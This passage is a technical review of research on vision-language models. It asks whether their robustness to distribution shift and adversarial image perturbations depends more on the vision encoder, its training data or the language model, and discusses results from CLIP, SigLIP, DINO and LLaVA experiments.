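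A CLIP model trained on several data sources doesn't necessarily gain the benefits of each. In CaptionNet, a model trained on ImageNet and LAION images scored 58.3% on the reference images and 31.7% under shift. Adding 375,000 YFCC images raised accuracy on the reference images by 3.7 points, but accuracy under shift by only 0.5. This is a single comparison of small models. Feuer and colleagues credit *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) with showing that any study of robustness has to control for the pretraining dataset.

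Which pretraining dataset is better also depends on the distribution shift. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) closely follows OpenAI's architectures and training recipe but uses public LAION data instead of OpenAI's private dataset. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, two large encoders of the same design were almost equally accurate on it (87.9% for OpenAI's and 87.3% for the LAION-trained one). OpenAI's encoder led by 71.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-A, but the LAION-trained encoder led by 64.8% to 62.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

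Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison of 83 CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers. They used ImageNet-X, a relabelling of ImageNet's test photographs that records what is unusual about each one, such as the object's pose or colour. For each of ten factors, they tested whether a model was more accurate on the affected images than its overall accuracy would predict. By this measure, CLIP models did better than the classifiers on six factors, including colour, texture and shape, worse on pose and on objects only partly in view, and about the same on background. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, and models trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million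 and 2 billion images all followed the same trend, which is further evidence that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

### What robust encoders have learned

If the data make the difference, they should leave some trace in the encoder. *Interpreting CLIP* looks for one by comparing 16 robust CLIP encoders with less robust models of the same architectures, 39 models in all. In many of the robust encoders, a few components of the output vector were far larger than the rest. The paper detects these outlier features with the kurtosis of the vector. For a vector $h$ with $d$ components, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

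$$\kappa(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

$\kappa$ is about 3 when the components are drawn from a normal distribution and close to $d$ when all but one are zero. For these encoders, $d$ is in the hundreds or thousands. The paper averages $\kappa$ over the ImageNet test images. The average was far above 3 for many robust encoders, but about 3 for ImageNet classifiers and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

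A high kurtosis may therefore be a sign of robustness that developers can check without shifted images. A low kurtosis is less informative, because fine-tuning the CLIP encoders on ImageNet removed the outlier features, yet most of these encoders remained considerably more robust than ordinary classifiers. There is no evidence that outlier features cause robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* suggests that large and varied training data produce both.

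The text used in training seems to affect which concepts an encoder learns, even when it does not affect robustness. For 1,197 concepts, such as "flower" or "swirly", the paper tested whether a direction in each encoder's output could distinguish images with the concept from images without it. CLIP encoders had such directions for more concepts than classifiers did. Two of the three non-robust encoders trained on ImageNet-Captions also had them for many concepts, but the third, whose captions included Flickr tags, had them for barely more than a classifier.

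### How general is the robustness?

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, the test images may not be new to it. In the most extreme case, a test image is itself in the training set. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* searched LAION-400M for near-identical copies of test images and found them for 3.8% of ImageNet-R and 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch. Excluding these images from the test sets changed the accuracy of a large CLIP model from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. Memorised copies can therefore hardly explain the results, although the paper notes that its search may have missed some.

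The check does not address similarity in a broader sense. A web dataset can contain thousands of sketches of ostriches without containing any from the test set, and training on them prepares an encoder for the test in a way that training on ImageNet does not. This fits with what Shi, Carlini and colleagues found, that accuracy on LAION-like images already predicts most of the LAION models' advantage. This kind of robustness would still be useful, since a developer who needs an encoder for sketches can choose one trained on many of them. But it gives little reason to expect the same encoder to work well on images unlike anything on the web, such as those from a new type of medical scanner.

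Web data can also contain misleading regularities. If most photographs of camels show a desert, an encoder can match many of them to the right caption by recognising sand. The usual test sets may not reveal this, because they were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the CounterAnimal dataset to study CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, and *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that the ImageNet variants may overstate CLIP's robustness. The comparison by Tu and colleagues also supports this, because CLIP showed no advantage on unusual backgrounds.

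### Can architecture outweigh data?

Shabtay and colleagues also argue that the design of the encoder can matter more than the amount of data. Most CLIP-type models use a transformer, which is built on self-attention. Their model, CLIMP, uses Mamba, which scans the image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. They trained CLIMP and several transformer versions on the same 12 million captioned images, starting from image encoders already trained on ImageNet. CLIMP had the highest average accuracy on five ImageNet variants. On one of them, ImageNet-O, it beat a transformer trained on 167 times as many images.

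The table compares the strongest transformer, RoPE-ViT, with the version of CLIMP that uses the Mamba-2 text encoder.

| Test set | RoPE-ViT | CLIMP (Mamba-2) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 34.4% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 40.1% | 49.8% |

Nearly all of CLIMP's lead comes from ImageNet-O. The other four shifted sets average 31.5% for RoPE-ViT and 31.6% for CLIMP. A version with the Mamba-1 text encoder averages about 32%. CLIMP is also 2.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, which is enough to account for its 2.6-point lead on ImageNetV2. On the other three sets, CLIMP is slightly behind RoPE-ViT despite its higher ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness there is probably lower.

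ImageNet-O is a strange basis for a claim about accuracy, because none of its images belong to the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. A model choosing among those classes has no correct answer available, so it is unclear what a higher top-1 accuracy would mean. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the dataset to test whether a model can recognise that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows. As *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes, its creators removed the standard classes from a larger version of ImageNet, then kept the remaining images that a standard classifier confidently assigned to one of those classes. Tu and colleagues accordingly use the dataset to measure how well a model separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

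The comparison also changes both the image encoder and the text encoder, because the transformers used LLaMA as their text encoder. When Shabtay and colleagues paired the Mamba image encoder with LLaMA too, its average accuracy over 28 classification datasets was 26.1%, compared with 27.3% for RoPE-ViT. With the Mamba-1 text encoder, it was 29.6%. These results do not show that the image encoder's architecture can replace varied training data as a source of robustness, though it may well matter for other purposes, such as matching high-resolution images with captions, where CLIMP has a clear lead.

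### Two roles of language

So far, this report has discussed language only as a training signal for the vision encoder. Captions determine which images are in the training set and which differences between them the encoder learns to represent. If the captions of ostrich photographs never mention the number of legs, training does little to make the encoder represent it. The captions have no further influence after training.

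The language model in a VLM has a different role from language supervision, because it processes the encoder's features every time the VLM answers a question. None of the experiments on CLIP-type models included such a component, so their finding that language supervision directly adds little robustness does not imply that the language model has little effect on a VLM's robustness.

If a VLM is more robust with a CLIP encoder than with an encoder trained only on images, CLIP's training captions may not be the reason, because the two encoders were usually trained on different images. Controlled comparisons therefore train CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same images before placing the encoders in LLaVA.

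## What happens to robustness when the vision encoder is exchanged

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Data or Language Supervision* with 10 million web images. They trained a CLIP encoder on the images and their captions, and a DINO encoder of the same architecture on the images alone. Before building any VLM, they trained linear classifiers on the features of both frozen encoders.

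| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newer images, same classes) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |

Training on captions helped CLIP distinguish car models and bird species but did not make it more robust. Accuracy fell by about 13 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 with either encoder, and DINO lost less than CLIP on CIFAR-10.1. Both shifts are mild, so the encoders might differ on sketches or unusual poses.

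In the same test, OpenAI's official CLIP encoder and the original DINO surprisingly both lost 10.6 points on ImageNetV2, although they had learned from different data. Fang and colleagues had reported a loss of about 6 points for the original CLIP models when the models classified images by comparing them with text labels. The linear classifier trained on ImageNet may have removed part of CLIP's advantage. If so, the robustness of a set of features depends partly on how the rest of the model uses them.

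Liu and colleagues then put each of their two encoders into LLaVA-1.5, trained both VLMs in the same way and compared them on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The VLM with CLIP scored 46.2% on general questions and the one with DINO 46.0%. On reasoning they scored 41.2% and 41.5%, and on documents and charts 33.2% and 33.1%. The only large difference was on two datasets that require reading text in photographs and on book covers, where CLIP led by 47.5% to 40.0%. The paper describes this 7.5-point gain as an advantage on text-heavy tasks such as tables and charts, but the two VLMs scored almost the same on documents and charts.

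These VLM results cover only accuracy, because the test included no shifted images. But they show that two encoders trained in very different ways can be almost interchangeable in a VLM when both have learned from the same images.

### Sixty models on a line

The 2025 working notes *VLM Robustness* cover robustness itself, with more than 60 VLMs and more than 60 encoders. They list no author but appear on the website of Yiming Liu of Tsinghua University, first author of the CLIP and DINO comparison. No finished paper seems to have followed.

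Each test set contains 5,000 questions with five options. The wrong options are classes close to the correct one in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts, because most models were nearly perfect when the wrong options were chosen at random. A second version used classes that look similar to the correct one and gave much the same results.

On a probit scale, accuracy under shift followed a line for each group of models. VLMs with a SigLIP encoder lay above those with a CLIP encoder, and VLMs with an encoder pretrained on web data lay above those whose encoder was trained only as part of the VLM. VLMs with different language models lay on the same line. According to the notes, the encoder primarily determines a VLM's robustness. This claim is about what explains the differences between models, not about what limits them. A better language model could still raise a VLM's accuracy on sketches by moving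 it along its line, without changing its effective robustness.

SigLIP's advantage is also hard to attribute to one cause, because SigLIP and CLIP differ in their training data and loss function, and often in size. Liu and colleagues trained encoders with each loss on their 10 million images, and the resulting VLMs averaged 40.8% with SigLIP's loss and 41.4% with CLIP's. The loss is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this test measured accuracy rather than robustness and used a small training set. The VLMs compared here were mostly ready-made, so those with SigLIP may also be newer and better in other ways.

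The notes are not peer-reviewed and are unfinished. Some headings have no text below them, and some results are stated in a single line without numbers. The notes also lack a control run of the same questions without the images. This matters because of how the options were chosen. If all four wrong options resemble the correct one, the correct one may be the option most similar to the rest, and a language model could favour it without the image.

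Suppose a VLM can answer 20% of the questions from the options alone, and gets 80% of the remaining questions right on ordinary images and 60% under shift. Its scores would be 84% and 68%, so the drop would be 16 points instead of 20. A baseline of slope 1 through the point (80%, 60%) predicts about 66% under shift for a model with 84% reference accuracy. The VLM would therefore appear to have 2 points of effective robustness, all due to the questions it can answer from the text alone.

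### Two explanations for the higher line

According to *VLM Robustness*, VLMs on average come closer than encoders alone to equal accuracy on both sets. The language shortcut could contribute to this, but the notes contain only two other explanations, which are hard to reconcile.

The first comes from a process of elimination. Changing the prompt wording or the image resolution moved models along their line but not off it. Only a thousand steps of instruction tuning brought a VLM onto the VLM line, so large amounts of such data could not be the reason. Training CLIP directly on the instruction data did not help either. Of the seven candidate explanations in the notes, only one remains, which is that a VLM uses the features of every image patch, whereas CLIP uses a single summary vector. But according to the same notes, a VLM given only the summary vector was just as robust.

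The second explanation is that training on questions teaches the model to select the visual evidence that remains reliable when the images change. The notes describe a test of this in which LLaVA-1.5 with a SigLIP encoder was turned into a model that outputs one vector per input, as CLIP does. After 400 steps of contrastive training, the model lay on the VLM line if it was trained on questions and answers, and on the CLIP line if it was trained on captions.

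If this result holds up, the encoder alone does not determine effective robustness, because the training task can change it with the encoder held fixed. But the two training sets also contained different images, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

### Does the slope formula separate encoder and task?

The notes support the second explanation with a formula for a frozen encoder, two classes and a linear classifier. They adapt this formula from a general theory of why models fall on a line.

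In test set $i$, the average feature vectors of the two classes are $\theta_i$ and $-\theta_i$, and $r_i$ is the strength of this signal relative to the noise. Training produces a classifier whose weights point in a direction $\theta_{\text{tr}}$, plus some random error. When the features have many dimensions, the many small random contributions to the classifier's score add up to a nearly normal distribution, and the accuracy satisfies

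$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_i) \approx c\; r_i \cos(\theta_i,\theta_{\text{tr}}).$$

The cosine is 1 if the classifier points in exactly the right direction for the test set and 0 if its direction is useless there. The factor $c$ depends on the amount of training data and on the training algorithm. It is the same for both test sets, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx S\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}), \qquad S=\frac{r_{\text{shift}}\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta_{\text{tr}})}{r_{\text{ref}}\cos(\theta_{\text{ref}},\theta_{\text{tr}})}.$$

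More training data increases $c$ and moves the classifier along the line. A training task that turns $\theta_{\text{tr}}$ towards $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ makes the line steeper.

The formula has no intercept, so every line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, and the lines can differ only in slope. A new encoder changes the $\theta_i$ and $r_i$, a new task changes $\theta_{\text{tr}}$, and both affect the result only through $S$. The formula therefore does not support the notes' summary of the theory, in which the encoder sets the height of the line and the task sets its slope.

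For example, if $S$ is 0.6 for one model and 0.8 for another, the formula predicts 78% and 85% accuracy under shift when reference accuracy is 90%, but 50% for both when it is 50%. A real difference in height between the lines would remain at 50% reference accuracy, so if the measured lines do differ in height, the theory needs another term to explain it.

The formula also does not explain why training on questions should help. The notes assume that such training improves the ratio of the cosines, and the steeper line then follows immediately from the definition of $S$. The notes report no measurements of the angles.

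### Crossing encoders with language models

Combining every encoder with every language model separates their effects more cleanly. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) did this in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, which extends their earlier comparison of CLIP models. They combined two encoders with three language models and tested the six resulting LLaVA models on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials.

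Each question offered the correct class and the three incorrect classes that a separate model ranked most likely, so the wrong options were particularly hard for that model. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three kinds of image for two sets of options, one chosen with ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and one chosen with CLIP itself.

| Encoder | Language model | Options chosen with ResNet-50 | Options chosen with CLIP |
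|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 92% | 14% |
| CLIP | Mistral | 81% | 32% |
| CLIP | Llama 2 | 88% | 37% |
| CLIP | Vicuna | 91% | 48% |
| SigLIP | None | 97% | 67% |
| SigLIP | Mistral | 79% | 39% |
| SigLIP | Llama 2 | 92% | 53% |
| SigLIP | Vicuna | 92% | 52% |

The language model at first appears to matter more than the vision encoder. With the ResNet-50 options, an analysis of variance over the six VLMs attributes 93% of the variance to the language model and 1% to the encoder. With the CLIP options, the shares are 59% and 30%.

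But this result depends heavily on Mistral, which did worst with both encoders. Without Mistral, the encoder accounts for 69% of the variance with the ResNet-50 options and the language model for only 12%. With the CLIP options, the encoder accounts for about 60% and the language model for 16%. The four remaining VLMs are within 4 points of each other with the ResNet-50 options, so there is little variance to explain there. The experiment can therefore support either the encoder or the language model as the main factor, depending on whether the comparison includes Mistral.

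With the CLIP options, the CLIP encoder alone scored 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the wrong options were the incorrect labels it scored highest. With Vicuna, the same encoder scored 48%, so its features must have contained useful information that CLIP's own comparison with the labels did not use. But part of the gain is a selection effect, because almost any model with different weaknesses would do better on questions chosen to mislead CLIP. With the ResNet-50 options, both encoders were more accurate on average without a language model than with one.

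Tu and colleagues conclude that neither the vision encoder nor the language model alone explains the results. They report accuracy on shifted images without a matching reference accuracy, so their figures cannot show effective robustness. The figures are also consistent with the claim that different language models lie on one line, because Mistral may be just as weak on ordinary photographs.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical question answering, measures how much performance drops. On three datasets of medical images, the choice of encoder alone changed the drop by up to 25% and calibration by up to 12%. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. These figures are the largest differences found rather than typical ones, and the size of a drop also depends on the model's initial accuracy.

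*Beyond Accuracy* also found weaknesses outside the encoder. Cross-modal perturbations lowered performance more than changes to the image or the question alone, which the paper attributes to misalignment between image and text. The more a perturbation changed the representation that combines image and text, the more performance fell (a rank correlation of 0.79).

### Encoders trained to withstand attacks

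The strongest evidence that robustness depends on the vision encoder comes from experiments with adversarial perturbations, in which the attacker has full access to the VLM. The results all concern robustness to deliberate attacks, not to natural shifts.

Replacing one ordinary encoder with another improves robustness only a little. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, paired each of four encoders with the same language model, Vicuna 7B, and allowed the attack to change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

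On unaltered photographs from the COCO dataset, the four VLMs scored between 102 and 119. Under a simple one-step attack, those with CLIP and SigLIP scored 94, compared with 82 for DINOv2 and 69 for an encoder trained on ImageNet. Under the strongest attack, all four scored between 2 and 7. Training on varied web images apparently made an encoder more robust to the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against the strongest one.

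With the same CLIP encoder, enlarging the language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered the caption score under the strongest attack from 12.5 to 7.0, but raised accuracy on questions that require general knowledge from 15.7% to 23.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a larger language model does not improve robustness. The caption scores support this conclusion, and the gain on knowledge questions might come from better guessing when the image is of little use.

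Results differ for encoders that have undergone adversarial training, in which the developer computes attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. FARE briefly fine-tunes CLIP in this way while keeping its features close to the original ones, so that the fine-tuned encoder fits into an existing VLM. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead takes encoders adversarially pretrained on billions of web images and trains the connector and language model to work with them. Under attacks with changes of up to 4 steps, the VLM with the largest of these encoders scored 76.6 on COCO captioning, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for ordinary CLIP.

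That encoder has about a billion parameters and CLIP's has 304 million, so the difference in size could have contributed. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) removed this difference in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by including AdvXLCLIP-L, a robust encoder of the same size as CLIP's. The table shows average caption scores on two datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with and without a strong attack of up to 8 steps.

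| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training on web images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

With AdvXLCLIP-L as its vision encoder, the VLM kept much of the encoder's robustness and lost little accuracy on unaltered images. ViT-B/16, which was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, worked much worse. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions in AdvXLCLIP-L's pretraining, but ViT-B/16 is also smaller and learned from far fewer images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

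They also tried to make the rest of the VLM robust with adversarial training during instruction tuning. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under attack were zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised question accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. Training the connector and language model this way therefore helped only when the encoder was already robust. Updating the encoder as well during this stage lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, presumably because it damaged what the encoder had learned earlier.

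A robust encoder does not protect a VLM that also uses an ordinary one. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues found that, under a somewhat weaker attack, adding ordinary CLIP as a second encoder lowered the COCO caption score from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker could still reach the language model through the vulnerable encoder.

Robustness to attacks also does not extend to every other kind of shift. *Robust-LLaVA* tests encoders on 15 types of ordinary corruption, each at increasing strength. For ten of them, ordinary CLIP lost a smaller share of its caption score than either FARE or the largest robust encoder. In fog, it lost 14% between the weakest and strongest level, while the largest robust encoder lost 57% and FARE lost 84%.

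### Encoders that look better on their own

The encoder that scores best on its own tests does not necessarily make the best VLM. In *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs with 18 different encoders (19 according to the conference abstract), using the full LLaVA-1.5 training. An encoder's size and its zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy on classes for which it saw no labelled training examples, correlated only weakly to moderately with the VLM's average score on nine benchmarks.

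The study measures accuracy, not robustness. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate correlation could exist without being significant. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that an encoder's rank when tested alone, including on robustness, will carry over to the VLM.

Among VLMs with the same language model and training recipe, differences in score come from the encoder, apart from random variation between training runs. These differences don't follow from the encoder's size or zero-shot accuracy, but that is not evidence that the encoder is unimportant.

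Li and colleagues propose that what matters is how well the structure of the encoder's features matches that of the language model's. If two photographs of ostriches have similar features and a photograph of a teapot has very different ones, the language model's vectors for texts about them should show the same pattern. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{GW}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|\,d_X(x,x')-d_Y(y,y')\,\big|\;\pi_{xy}\,\pi_{x'y'}.$$

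Here $x$ and $x'$ are feature vectors of images, and $y$ and $y'$ are the language model's vectors for texts. The terms $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the angles between vectors within each set, rescaled to be comparable. The weights $\pi$ match images to texts, and the minimum is over all possible matchings. The formula never compares an image vector directly with a text vector, because they belong to different spaces and the comparison would be meaningless.

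Over more than 60 training runs, this distance predicted the VLM's accuracy better than size or zero-shot accuracy did. Li and colleagues also prove that if a worst-case version of the distance and the matching error are both small, a fairly smooth connector can map one set of vectors to the other. A large distance, however, does not prove that the mapping is difficult.

The attack experiments suggest that compatibility may matter for robustness too. Before training any VLM, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to those of ordinary CLIP and attacked the mapped encoders on classification tasks. The large encoders with web pretraining remained accurate after this mapping, and the same encoders made LLaVA robust. The ViT-B/16 encoder did poorly in both tests. Malik and colleagues put only a few robust encoders through both tests, and compatibility varied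 together with size and pretraining data, so its separate contribution remains uncertain.

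## What the language model does with the visual features it receives

Swapping the encoder changes which features reach the language model but reveals little about how well the language model uses them. To study that, researchers keep the encoder fixed and compare different ways of getting an answer from its features. Most of these experiments use ordinary images, so they provide only indirect evidence about robustness. If a language model does not use a detail in clear photographs, an encoder that preserves that detail in shifted photographs will hardly make the answers more robust.

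### Good features, near-chance answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, joined four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a classifier trained on ImageNet. The encoders stayed frozen, so each VLM received exactly the features that its encoder produces alone. The researchers chose six multiple-choice tasks that depend on the image and not on expert knowledge:

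- Semantic correspondence: find the point on a second object that matches a marked point on the first, such as the left ear of another cat.
- Low-level matching: find the same point in a second photograph of a scene, taken in different light or from a different angle.
- Object affordance: find the point with the same function, such as the handle of a different tool.
- Depth: decide which of two objects is closer to the camera.
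- Art style: decide which of two paintings has the same style as a third.
- 3D object awareness: decide which of three or four images shows a different object from the rest.

They compared the VLM's answers with a direct readout, a simple rule applied to the encoder's features. For the three matching tasks, the rule picks the candidate point whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the reference point. The rules for art style and 3D objects also compare features without training. Only depth needed a trained network, which estimates distances from the features.

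The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the encoders. In the last column, the VLM received a blank image.

| Task | Chance | DINOv2 readout | DINOv2 VLM | CLIP readout | CLIP VLM | CLIP VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
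| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D object awareness | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On four of the six tasks, the real image changed the CLIP VLM's accuracy by less than 3 points. The VLMs also chose certain answer letters more often than others, in much the same proportions with and without an image. This probably explains the scores below chance, because a model that nearly always picks the same letter is right roughly as often as that letter is the correct answer.

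DINOv2 had the best readout on five tasks, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any. Fu and colleagues conclude that a VLM's score can be a poor guide to the quality of its encoder. However, most of the VLMs scored so close to chance that their ranking could easily be accidental.

The comparison also favours the readout because, in the matching tasks, it gets the coordinates of the marked points, while the VLM has to find small letters in two images stitched together at low resolution. Models that accept separate images did only somewhat better on 3D object awareness. Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, and LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3-V stayed near chance, while the four encoders' readouts scored between 48% and 60%.

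According to the paper, the language model was also frozen while the connector was trained. If so, the language model never learned to process image features, which would make its failure less surprising. But the same kind of drop appeared in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Fu and colleagues tested whether the connector or the early layers of the language model destroy the information before the model can use it. For four of the tasks, they applied the readouts to the image tokens after the connector and after each layer of the language model. The readouts' accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it fell sharply in some cases. The information was still present at the image tokens through most of the model but had little influence on the answer.

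To test whether the models had misunderstood the questions, the researchers placed one, five or ten trainable vectors before the question and adjusted only these vectors on 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy rose slightly, and using more than five vectors did not improve it further.

They then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model raised accuracy more than training either other part. It also shifted the language model's attention in the early layers towards the reference and candidate points, which training the encoder or the connector did not do consistently. The gains were smaller on 3D object awareness, possibly because the training images were computer renderings and the test images were more varied.

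Training the language model also reduced its preference for particular letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference by the total variation distance between the distribution of the model's answers, $p$, and that of the correct answers, $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

With four equally frequent correct letters, a model that always answers "A" has a distance of 0.75. On low-level matching, training the language model reduced the distance from 0.494 to 0.121, while it was 0.364 after training the connector and 0.500 after training the encoder. On depth, where the distance was already small, it rose slightly. The gain in accuracy is more important than the lower distance, because random guessing in the right proportions would reduce the distance to zero without any improvement in vision.

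These experiments support the claim that the language model was the bottleneck on most of these tasks, but they do not show that the encoders were good enough for all of them. SigLIP's readout, for example, scored 24.8% on object affordance, no better than guessing.

### What the language model adds to CLIP

The language model looks much more useful when compared with CLIP's own way of answering. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains the same encoder with the same frozen weights. Their main test, What'sUp, has pairs of photographs that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. The model chooses between two captions for each photograph. Pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both choices are correct, so guessing gives 25%.

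On one left/right subset, CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the photographs but had a pair accuracy of only 1.9%, so it must have given both photographs the same caption in about 94% of the pairs. LLaVA scored 96.6% on single photographs and 93.2% on pairs. The features must therefore encode how the objects are arranged, even though CLIP hardly uses this information when it compares an image with a caption. LLaVA's advantage was smaller on other tests. On Winoground, where the two captions contain the same words in a different order, its pair accuracy was 39.8% and CLIP's was 27.8%.

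Li and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and changed one or two things at a time to find the cause. The table shows pair accuracy on the same left/right subset.

| Model | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's training data | 1.9% |
| CLIP with patch features | 9.7% |
| CLIP with patch features and position information | 22.3% |
| The same, with a text encoder made from Llama 3 | 10.7% |
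| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with small add-on matrices | 68.9% |
| The same, with only CLIP's summary vector as input | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 converted into a CLIP-type model, question in the prompt | 95.1% |
| The same, without the question | 0.0% |

LLaVA's training data did not help CLIP. LLaVA lost nearly all its ability without patch features. In the working notes on *VLM Robustness*, a VLM with only the summary vector was just as robust, but the questions were about an object's class. The summary vector may well be enough to recognise a mug but not to locate it relative to a plate.

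Even with patch features and their positions, CLIP remained below chance. The question had the largest effect. For the converted model, Li and colleagues used the language model's final vector to represent the image and trained the model with a contrastive loss, as in CLIP. This model performed as well as ordinary LLaVA when the prompt included the question, so generating text isn't necessary, but it failed completely without the question. According to Li and colleagues, this is because the question determines how much each image token contributes to the result.

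The converted model still passes the patches and the question through all the layers of a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that CLIP could do the same without one. The text encoder made from Llama 3 processed only the captions, not the image, and brought no improvement. The improvement in the converted model therefore probably comes from processing the image and question together rather than from better language understanding. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one encoder and note that they could not train the CLIP variants from scratch.

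### Rebuilding missing context

The language model can also make up for some weaknesses in the visual features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) studied this with parts of animals and people. A patch that shows a cat's ear may be hard to identify alone, and self-attention in the encoder normally adds information from the rest of the cat. The researchers blocked attention between the patches of a part and all other patches, either in the encoder, the language model or both.

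They measured the effect with the logit lens, which applies the language model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and so converts it into a ranking of words. If the correct word, such as "ear", has rank $k$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score for a patch is

$$r = 1-\frac{\log k}{\log |V|}.$$

Each part is scored by its best patch, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place, so it does not mean that the model identifies 80% of the parts. Unmodified LLaVA models averaged about 0.8 or more over 2,840 parts in 567 images.

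When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention only in the language model, the scores fell slightly, which suggests that CLIP's features already contained most of the context. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the scores a lot. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the scores recovered most of the way to normal in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but less in the two 7-billion-parameter models.

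This result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the blocked encoder still passed on the contents of every patch, which the language model combined later. Blur or fog removes information from the patches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the encoder and the language model can share the work of building context than that a language model can compensate for an encoder's errors on shifted images.

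Some of the recovery may also come from association. Once neighbouring patches indicate a cat, the language model may raise the rank of "ear", "tail" and "paw" together, regardless of which part a patch shows. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* builds on the idea of shared work with a design in which the language model serves as an extension of the encoder. The language model has separate weights for image tokens and lets these tokens exchange information in both directions.

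### Between CLIP and a trained probe

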